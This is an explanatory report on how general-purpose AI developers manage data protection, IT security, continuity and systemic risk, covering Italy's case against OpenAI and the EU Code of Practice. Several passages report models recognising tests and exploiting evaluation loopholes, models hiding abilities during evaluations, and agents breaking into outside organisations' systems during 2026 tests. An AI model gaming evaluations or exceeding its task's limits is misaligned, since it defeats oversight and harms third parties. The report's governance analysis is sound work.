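# Internal risk management and governance at general-purpose AI developers

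## What data protection, IT security and business continuity give a model developer

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Developers train a model on large collections of text, images and other data, refine it, test it, and then offer it as an online service or publish it for others to run. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

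A model developer has to protect the personal data in its training material, its users' conversations and their account records. It also has to protect its model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An intruder in its training systems could alter a model as well as copy it. If the developer's service stops, so do the products that other companies have built on it. A model can also harm people who have no account or contract with the developer, such as the victim of a fraud that someone wrote with the model's help, or the owner of a computer that an agent broke into. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code.

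Banks, hospitals and software companies have long had to protect data, systems and services, and they have developed written rules for doing so. A model developer can adopt many of these rules, but they cover harm to people outside the company far less well.

### Three established practices

Data protection in Europe is based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which puts its main duties on the "controller", the body that determines why and how personal data are processed. A developer that decides what to do with its users' conversations is a controller. Under the accountability principle, a controller must comply with the law's rules on personal data and be able to demonstrate that it does. In practice, according to *Accountability*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), this means documenting data protection practices and choices.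 A company that handled data properly but kept no record of its decisions would therefore have trouble demonstrating compliance. The risk that matters under the GDPR is the risk to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned, regardless of the cost to the company.

The reference point for IT security is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), known as ISO 27001. It sets requirements for an information security management system, which is a documented cycle of planning, operating, checking and improving controls. The system must preserve three properties of information: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody can improperly change it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). Stealing a copy of model weights breaches confidentiality, and tampering with a training run breaches integrity. The requirements are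 generic, and ISO/IEC expect each organisation to scale the system to its needs, but a company that claims conformity may not leave out any of the main clauses. *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that companies can have their conformity certified. However, the assessment measures a company against its own security requirements, so a certificate is good evidence that the company runs the cycle but weaker evidence that its defences would stop a capable thief.

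ISO's *Security and resilience* (2019), or ISO 22301, defines business continuity as the capability to continue delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a capacity set in advance. The central tool is the business impact analysis, in which a company works out how the effects of a disruption develop over time. An hour without a chat service may annoy its users, while a day without it may stop a hospital's transcription or a bank's customer desk. The company uses this analysis to set its requirements, including how fast it must restore each service. A third edition of the standard is in preparation, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists 10 May 2026 as the end of the comment period on the committee draft.

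Data protection, IT security and business continuity overlap. Under the GDPR, a controller's security measures can include the ability to restore access to personal data after an incident and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work, both of which are also part of continuity and security management. The GDPR differs from the two ISO standards in who sets the aim. A company chooses whether to adopt the standards, which help it meet needs it has largely defined for itself, but the GDPR binds a controller whatever its appetite for risk.

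### The management-system cycle

ISO 27001 and ISO 22301 share a structure, so a company can run one management system for both. ISO describes this system as a cycle of Plan, Do, Check, Act. The company analyses its situation, and top management sets a policy. The company then sets objectives, trains staff and runs the system day to day. It measures the results, carries out internal audits and management reviews, and corrects problems.

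An invented example shows the cycle at a developer. Managers decide which roles need access to the model weights. They set a target, such as removing access within 24 hours when someone leaves the company, and name a person responsible for meeting it. Engineers implement the rule. Some months later, an auditor checks a sample of leavers and finds that employees lost access on time but several contractors kept it for weeks, because contractors are not in the personnel database that triggers the cut-off. Management reviews the finding and has the contractor records connected to the cut-off system.

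Closing the contractors' accounts would have fixed the cases in the sample but would not have prevented later ones. ISO therefore defines corrective action as action that eliminates the cause of a failure and prevents its recurrence. It also calls for an auditor who is not responsible for the thing being audited. In the example, the engineers who run the access rule might well have sampled only employees, because the database they use lists only employees.

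### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A control is any technical or organisational measure that changes a risk. *Control Functions*, a chapter of a security handbook, first divides controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens. At a developer, this could be a rule that no one can open the store of model weights without a physical security key. A detective control notices an event while or after it happens. This could be an alarm that goes off when an unusual amount of data leaves that store. A corrective control limits the damage and restores a safe state. The handbook mentions that this last type can be divided further into response (cutting the intruder's connection) and recovery (rebuilding the affected machines from a clean copy).

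The labels describe what a control does in a given event, so one measure can have two labels. For example, when a developer suspends the account of a user who has been writing malware, it corrects the current misuse and prevents that account's next attempt.

Correction helps more with some assets than with others. A developer can restore a service that has gone down, and its customers lose only some hours of use. Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied to an outsider's server, so correction helps only while the copying is still under way. The way a developer releases a model also affects how much it can correct later. Bengio and colleagues note that staged release, or access through an online service, leaves more options if misuse or unexpected harm appears. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of those options and has to rely on the precautions it took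 before release.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or system can complete it alone. It is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for free, whereas the ISO standards cost money. The control's purpose, according to the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. A dishonest employee can still do harm, but only with an accomplice, who is hard to find and may reveal the plan.

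A developer might have one engineer request a copy of the weights for a test, a manager in another team approve it, and a third person log what leaves storage. NIST specifically says that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, because they could otherwise grant themselves access and delete the record of it. NIST also wants organisations to look across all their systems together, because a person may have rights in two systems that look harmless separately but together let them carry out the whole operation alone.

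NIST's wording on separation of duties refers to individuals and roles. Developers now let agents write code, and may let other agents review it. If both agents run on the same model, the company has two accounts and two log entries, but it is doubtful that the review is independent, because whatever misled the first agent may also mislead the second. The principle applies readily to agents, but developers need to rethink what counts as a separate party.

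### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls apply, and residual risk is what remains after they do. Many developers have written safety frameworks, their own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models, and these commonly make a similar distinction. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks require developers to evaluate a model's capabilities before mitigation, and then to provide either an analysis of the residual risk or a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. If a developer tests a new model without its filters and finds that it gives real help with breaking into computer networks, that result is close to a measure of inherent risk. The developer then adds filters, vets the users who get access to the strongest features, monitors for abuse, and has testers try again. What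 the testers can still obtain is only a rough indication of the residual risk, because they may have missed something.

In ordinary security management, the company's leadership then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025) calls it vital that directors and senior leaders always clearly understand the organisation's cybersecurity risk. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, as reproduced in Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST CSF 2.0 Subcategories*, advises companies to refine their objectives and risk appetite periodically in light of residual risk.

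A firm that accepts the risk of losing its own trade secrets will bear much of the loss itself, but a developer that accepts a residual risk of its model aiding an attack on a hospital accepts that risk on the hospital's behalf. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no established mechanism in early 2026 for validating such decisions before a release.

### Layered controls in numbers

Defence in depth means using several overlapping layers of control, so that when one fails another still works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces 100 unauthorised attempts a year to reach its model weights. Prevention stops 95 of them. Detection catches 80% of the remaining five, which is four, and correction comes in time for 90% of those four, or 3.6 on average. This leaves an average of 1.4 harmful events a year, made up of the one that went undetected and the 0.4 that were detected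 but not corrected in time. The 100 attempts represent the inherent risk, and the 1.4 harmful events represent the residual risk.

With *N* attempts, prevention rate *p*, detection rate *d* and timely-correction rate *c*, the expected number of harmful events is *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *dc*). Here that is 100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.72) = 1.4.

The formula assumes that an attempt that gets past prevention is no harder to detect than any other. Suppose the login system and the alarm both rely on the same administrator accounts. An intruder who steals one of these accounts can get past the login and also switch off the alarm. If two of the five successful attempts use this route, detection misses both. It still catches 2.4 of the other three, and correction comes in time for 2.16 of those. The harmful events are now 5 − 2.16 = 2.84 a year, about twice as many as before, although each control still performs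 at its stated rate on the attempts that reach it.

Suppose the developer tries the obvious remedy and buys a second alarm that catches 80% of what the first misses, but connects it to the same administrator accounts.

| Per year (invented figures) | Independent layers | Shared fault | Shared fault, second alarm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past prevention | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, invisible to detection | 0 | 2 | 2 |
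| Caught | 4 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Corrected in time | 3.6 | 2.16 | 2.59 |
| Harmful events | 1.4 | 2.84 | 2.41 |

The second alarm reduces the figure only to 2.41. Even perfect alarms on those accounts would leave 2.3, which is the two attempts they cannot detect plus a tenth of the other three. The developer would do better to keep one alarm and put it under separate administrators, which returns the figure to 1.4. Independence between layers matters more than their number because an added layer helps only against events it can detect, and layers that share a fault miss the same events. Separation of duties is largely a way to achieve that independence.

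The problem is worse with real attackers than in the example, which treats the two invisible attempts as a fixed share. Skilled intruders will look for the shared fault, and once they find it, most successful attempts may exploit it. Developers also do not usually know their own rates, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI safeguards perform across real uses as limited. A calculation like this is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

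When hundreds of products run on one general-purpose model, a single flaw can appear in all of them at once. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the factors that could make a model's impact severe or catastrophic. A developer runs the same risk internally if it uses one model to do work, monitor that work and investigate the alarms.

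### Where the practices stop

A definition of "threat" reproduced in a glossary by the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) at NIST shows fairly exactly where IT security ends. It covers harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, but only if the harm comes about through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. A paying customer who gets a working model to draft a convincing fraud does none of this. The model's weights are still secret and intact, the service is up, and no personal data need have leaked, so security and continuity staff would see nothing unusual.

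Barrett and colleagues try to close part of this gap. Their profile adapts two general guides to AI risk, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894, for developers of large models. Most of it is familiar risk management, but it considers harm to a wider range of people. They ask a developer to identify foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, to set limits on the risk it will tolerate, and to check both before each major decision to go on with development or release. They also ask it to keep track of risks that nobody can yet measure. When several companies share a product, Barrett and colleagues assign each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, which for many risks will be the developer.

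Testing methods are harder to borrow, because the standards assume that a system behaves the same way under audit as in use. That is a fair assumption for a door lock or a backup, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. None of the three practices includes a procedure for testing a system that may recognise it is being tested.

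Developers' own safety frameworks do not settle which established practices apply either. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks do not fully align with international risk-management standards and typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. In early 2026, there were still few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks. A developer that faces a new risk or reviews a past incident therefore has to work out which established practices it can use unchanged, which it has to extend, and where none of them offers a precedent.

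## Data protection: the ChatGPT data breach of 2023 and Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority was one of the first regulators to act against a developer of general-purpose AI models. Its case against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began with an ordinary software fault in March 2023 and grew into an inquiry into how OpenAI trained its models. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. A court annulled the decision in March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish authority, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The case file is still useful to other developers because it contains OpenAI's answers to each charge and the dates of its internal documents.

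### The fault of 20 March 2023

ChatGPT's servers keep copies of user information in Redis, an open-source storage program, so they don't have to query the main database for every request. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the servers shared a pool of connections to Redis. A server sent a request over a connection, collected the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If a request was cancelled after it was sent but before the server collected the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but when the leftover data happened to be of the type the server expected, the server showed one user's data to another.

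The flaw was in a library that connects servers to Redis. OpenAI triggered it at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to its own server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of someone else's new chat. Payment data may also have been visible for 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These data included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. Full card numbers did not leak, and OpenAI believes that very few users' data reached someone else.

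The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), later reconstructed the events in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI's first warning came from a user who reported the anomaly at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours after the change. The company took ChatGPT offline, had the library corrected and searched its logs for the people affected. It also improved its logging and added a check that data from Redis belong to the user who requested them. That check is probably the most valuable repair, because it can stop a mix-up whatever the cause.

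The language model was not involved in the leak. A web shop using the same library could have shown its customers each other's orders. The established practices of testing changes, monitoring for errors and checking data before displaying it apply to model developers without adaptation.

### The emergency order and the fine

The Garante opened its inquiry after reading press reports of the leak. On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people.

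On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had published a notice about training, added an age question at registration and provided a form that let people object to its use of their data or ask for the data to be erased.

This emergency order had a clearer effect on OpenAI's practices than the later fine. OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. However, users had already been able to opt out of training through the support desk since the launch, and through an online form since February 2023.

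The Garante brought formal charges against OpenAI in January 2024 and issued its final decision, No. 755, on 2 November 2024. It set the fine at about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023.

| Charge | Garante's finding | OpenAI's defence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification (Article 33) | OpenAI did not notify the Garante, although the leak potentially affected 440 users in Italy | It notified the Irish authority in time and expected it to inform the others | €320,000 |
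| Legal basis for training (Articles 5(2) and 6) | OpenAI could not prove that it had identified one before the launch | ChatGPT began as a research preview, and the GDPR applied only once Europeans took it up as a service | Part of €9 million |
| Transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13) | The privacy policy was only in English and did not explain training | It had published research papers and posts for years, and a pop-up warned users | Part of €9 million |
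| Age checks (Articles 24 and 25(1)) | There were none at registration | Neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires them | Part of €9 million |
| Information campaign (Article 83(5)(e)) | OpenAI ran it without the required agreement and reached too few people | It acted in good faith on a short deadline | €5.68 million |

The leak that started the case accounts for about 2% of the fine. The Garante treated it as minor because few people were affected, the data were not especially sensitive and OpenAI had reacted fast. The part of the fine for the information campaign, one of the nine conditions, was almost eighteen times as large. The Garante wanted the campaign to run on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with its content agreed in advance. By the deadline OpenAI had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, advertisements in two newspapers and a web page, and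 had not asked for approval. A company that tracks software faults closely can easily fail to track a regulator's order with the same care, so it makes sense to give each condition an owner, a deadline and a record of approval.

### The annulment

Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one "lead" authority for processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the leak. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

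The Garante reasoned that it could punish infringements already complete by that date, but that the Irish regulator had jurisdiction over those still in progress. It therefore referred two issues to the Irish regulator, false statements about people and the validity of OpenAI's later choice of legal basis.

The Court of Rome rejected this division on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had pointed out that the opinion concerned "mainly" continuing infringements, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court also objected that an authority would have to examine the substance of an infringement to find out whether it was entitled to examine it. Other national authorities had already passed their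 OpenAI files to Ireland. Because the court upheld this first objection, it did not consider OpenAI's other nine, which included its answers to every charge.

The law firm WSGR, which represented OpenAI, presented the judgment as a client success without mentioning that the court decided the case on jurisdiction. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the judgment a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits, but adds that the alleged infringements remain open and will "presumably" go to the Irish authority. A commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned the size of the fine but found the underlying breaches hard to dispute. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the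 court never examined OpenAI's compliance. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

The Garante's legal conclusions therefore have no force, and no court has confirmed or refuted them. Many of the facts in the file are more reliable because they come from OpenAI itself.

### Accountability and the date on a document

Article 5(2) sets out the accountability principle, and Article 24 turns it into an organisational duty. The controller must take technical and organisational measures that fit the risk, be able to demonstrate that they work as the law requires, and update them when necessary. According to the Garante, accountability is meant both to push companies to limit harm beforehand and to leave evidence for a later inspection.

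OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By its own account, it started to document its legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and finished the first draft on 24 February, 86 days after the launch. It chose "legitimate interest", which allows a company to process personal data without consent if its interest is genuine, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. OpenAI could not show that it had made this choice by the launch, although it may well have had good reasons for it then. One of the documents it submitted had no date.

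OpenAI said that it had not expected ChatGPT to succeed with consumers, had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and faced questions from many authorities at once. The Garante answered that the law applies from the moment a company offers a service, however popular it becomes, and that a shortage of staff is no excuse. The dispute matters to any developer that releases an experimental model to see what people do with it, because if the duties depended on popularity, millions of people could be using the model before the developer had to write the assessment.

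A developer can avoid the problem by requiring a named manager to sign a dated assessment before any model goes online, and by keeping earlier versions of the assessment when it is revised. This takes little effort, but it proves only that someone considered the question in time. An earlier assessment of training data would not have prevented the Redis fault, and the case does not show how much harm earlier paperwork would have avoided.

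### Protection by design and security

Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into a system when choosing how it will work, and to keep it there while the system runs. The Garante applied this to age checks. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission up to 18, but OpenAI did not ask users their age when they registered, so it relied on children to follow these rules themselves.

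The remedy created a new privacy problem, because checking ages means collecting faces or identity documents. OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti, which estimated age from a selfie or read it from an identity document, and sent back only a session number and the result. This is a fairly pure example of data protection by design, because OpenAI never received the documents and so could not leak them. OpenAI also wrote a separate impact assessment for the checks. It reported that the estimates had an average error of 1.79 years, which is too imprecise to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

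Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, for example through encryption. A leak alone does not prove an infringement, because appropriate security can still fail. The Garante never charged OpenAI under Article 32, but the closing order of its decision lists the article among those infringed. This discrepancy might have mattered on appeal if the court had considered the substance of the case.

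### Notification within 72 hours

Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the competent authority after learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can send missing details later, and it must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell those affected as well.

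OpenAI met the 72-hour deadline but notified only the Irish authority, on 23 March 2023, the day before it formally set up its Irish subsidiary. The Garante found that, without an establishment in the EU, OpenAI should have notified the authority of every member state with affected users. OpenAI had already broken down the number of users by country, so the additional notices would have taken little work if it had prepared a list of recipients beforehand. A developer needs this list before an incident, along with a deputy for the person who sends the notices and a separate list of recipients for AI laws, which set their own reporting deadlines.

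OpenAI also informed the users who might have been affected, and described this as voluntary because it considered the risk low. The Garante initially took it as an admission that the risk was high. If authorities draw that inference, a cautious legal department may advise silence in borderline cases. A company can partly protect itself against the inference by writing a risk assessment on the day of the breach that states why it is informing people anyway.

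In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk. ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as undecided in June 2026. Going by OpenAI's own assessment of the March leak, the company would not have had to notify any authority under the proposed rule. The internal record would then be even more important, because an inspector would have little else to help reconstruct a breach that the company had classed as minor.

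### An impact assessment for training on conversations

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The Garante used the late date of OpenAI's assessment as evidence on the question of legal basis, but did not charge the company under Article 35.

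If a developer wants to train its next model on user conversations, "improving our services" is too vague a purpose because it covers almost anything. The Garante criticised OpenAI's privacy policy for similar wording. A purpose such as "reducing wrong answers to programming questions" is specific enough to test. It also makes it easier to judge whether the data is necessary, because the developer can exclude conversations about health or divorce and check whether paid testers would supply equally good examples.

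The risks include a model repeating a user's secret to a stranger, employees reading intimate conversations, and the exposure of information about people who never used the service. For example, a user who asks for advice about a colleague's drinking can opt out of training, but the colleague does not know that the information was shared.

The developer could start with the measures that OpenAI described to the Garante. OpenAI separated conversations from user accounts, filtered out personal identifiers, had people review material before it went into labelled training sets, and let users opt out.

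The developer needs at least a rough estimate of the residual risk. In an invented example, one million conversations remain after opt-outs, and 30,000 of them contain something that identifies a person. A filter cleans 95% of these, leaving 1,500. Reviewers then read a random tenth and remove every case they find, leaving 1,350. The kind of conversation that remains matters more than the total. Filters find names and telephone numbers easily but may miss a rare illness mentioned together with a small village, and a tired reviewer from another country may miss it too. The people still in the data could therefore be those whom neighbours would recognise most easily. The developer would do better to exclude health conversations than to double the number of reviewers.

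If the developer expects a high risk to remain despite its measures, Article 36 requires it to consult the authority before it starts processing the data. Developers' own safety frameworks generally lack this kind of outside check before a decision. However, the check has a weakness, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation.

### The data protection officer

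Articles 37 to 39 provide for someone inside the company to question such decisions. A company must appoint a data protection officer if its core activities involve large-scale, regular monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data. The officer advises on impact assessments, monitors compliance (including staff training) and is the authority's contact. The company must involve the officer early and provide the necessary resources. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may have other duties only if they do not conflict with this role.

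This applies separation of duties to judgement, since a head of model training who was also the data protection officer would be reviewing their own choice of data. The officer has no veto, so management can go ahead against the officer's advice, but it remains responsible if it does. A developer could give the person who assesses other severe risks the same protection from dismissal and the same right to report directly to top management. The GDPR has tested legal wording for this, but the Italian case doesn't show how well it works, because the Garante brought no charge about OpenAI's data protection officer.

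### Personal data in model weights

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A company can erase someone's data from a customer database by deleting the relevant row. OpenAI told the Garante that its model consists of strings of numbers and code and is not a database, and that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once training has broken them down into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

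The EDPB was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must be very unlikely to reveal those data, whether through direct extraction or through queries, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge this case by case and expect documentation such as test results. A developer that claims anonymity therefore has to attack its own model and document the attacks. It should also repeat the tests, because extraction methods may improve.

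OpenAI handles requests to erase personal data by stopping ChatGPT from returning the data and by filtering it out of the training material for future models. Neither step removes what the current model's weights may have retained. If OpenAI blocks the data with a filter outside the model, anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. Correction has similar limits. OpenAI tries to fix a false statement about a person through further training, and if that fails, it blocks information about the person.

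The alternative is to retrain the model without the data, which is hardly proportionate for a single request. But for large-scale unlawful training, the EDPB said an authority could order a company to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if lesser measures were not possible and the order was proportionate. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to record where their training data came from and to keep doubtful collections separate, so that they can leave them out of the next training run. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB also expects companies that build on someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

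### Harms without personal data

The steps in a GDPR impact assessment are also useful for risks unrelated to personal data. A company assesses possible harm to people outside it, considers measures to reduce that harm before processing begins, and judges what risk remains. A developer needs to take the same steps when it assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon. However, the legal duty to write an impact assessment depends on the processing of personal data. If a developer trained a model only on chemistry textbooks and computer-generated problems containing no personal data, the GDPR would not require an impact assessment for that training, however dangerous the resulting model was.

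The data protection officer would probably not be the right person to assess it either, because the job requires knowledge of data protection law and practice. A developer can use the same form of assessment and give its assessors the same independence as the officer, but it needs chemists, biologists and security specialists to supply the content. The EU deals with such harms from the most capable models under a different law, the AI Act, which requires developers to assess systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to those models.

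## Risk identification: the EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's framework under it

The AI Act states the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in only a few lines. The detailed procedure is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how a developer identifies risks, decides which of them it can accept, and reports serious incidents. OpenAI signed the Code and describes how it carries out the procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026.

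One of the risks is cyber offence, in which a model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems. It is a useful example to follow through the whole procedure because OpenAI has defined detailed tiers for it and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, in July 2026.

### Whom the Code covers

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission is reviewing this threshold.

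Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork, although Samwald and colleagues add that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that have not signed must show compliance another way.

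OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The company also has an older set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI's staff have to know which definition applies to each decision.

### Enforcement since August 2026

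The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, its AI Office received documents from developers and discussed them in "technical compliance dialogues". According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these dialogues remain the office's first choice. If they are not enough, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require measures against a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that represented OpenAI in the Italian case, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

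The Commission used these powers within the first month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data, so that number overstates the attention to systemic risk. In the other set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

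In October the AI Office began looking into incidents from the summer, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

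Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the office will not apply the rules to the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports this argument, since signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release.

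OpenAI's framework is narrower here. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight. Whatever a court decides about the exemption, a developer would be unwise to wait until shortly before release to begin assessing a model, because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, when the agents already had the tools to do damage.

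### Listing risks and writing scenarios

A signatory starts with five broad types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under these headings, it lists the specific risks its model could pose, using research, past incidents and near misses. Samwald and colleagues give examples including major accidents, public mental health, the concentration of power and "non-human welfare".

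The developer then asks of each risk on the list whether it grows with the model's abilities, whether it could develop faster than countermeasures, whether the damage would be reversible, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. It also looks for sources of the risk, including the model's abilities, its tendencies, and the tools it can use. It keeps only those risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. They must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

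Whatever this search finds, the developer has to add four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The fixed list prevents a team from overlooking or arguing away the best-known dangers of its own model. The open search is meant to find risks that are not yet on any list. OpenAI's framework names only the four specified risks. The company may have looked further and found nothing that met the definition, but the framework lists no rejected candidates, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was.

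For each risk, the developer writes scenarios describing how the model could lead to the harm. Two invented examples for cyber offence show why these scenarios are needed. In the first, a criminal gang that can currently attack one hospital at a time uses a model to find a flaw in widely used scheduling software, and attacks forty hospitals in one weekend. In the second, an agent that is supposed to attack a practice target attacks a real company instead. Testers who had only the first scenario would measure how much the model helps a small group, but might never check whether it keeps to the limits of its task when nobody is misusing it.

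IT security staff do similar work, called threat modelling, and their skills carry over well. However, they usually imagine attacks on their own company, whereas in these scenarios the developer's product harms other people.

### Analysing a risk

The developer then gathers information that does not depend on its model, such as how quickly hospitals repair known flaws. It tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. After release, it keeps monitoring how people use the model.

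Under the Code, testers must try at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario would, with equivalent tools and preparation. They must also guard against a model hiding its abilities during a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, and they generally expect independent outside evaluators to test the model too.

OpenAI first runs automated tests that approximate a dangerous ability, and it decides in advance which score would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. A score below that level can help rule the tier out. If the model scores above it, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts, because the score alone does not prove that the model has reached the tier. OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a test as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

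Suppose a developer decides that solving 60% of a set of cyber tasks would indicate tier 2, and its model solves 26 out of 50, or 52%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 66%, so the developer cannot rule out a true rate above 60%. If the model solves 52% of 200 tasks, the interval narrows to about 45% to 59%, just below the threshold. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. If attackers with better tools could raise the model's score by five percentage points, the true rate could again be above 60%, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not reveal this.

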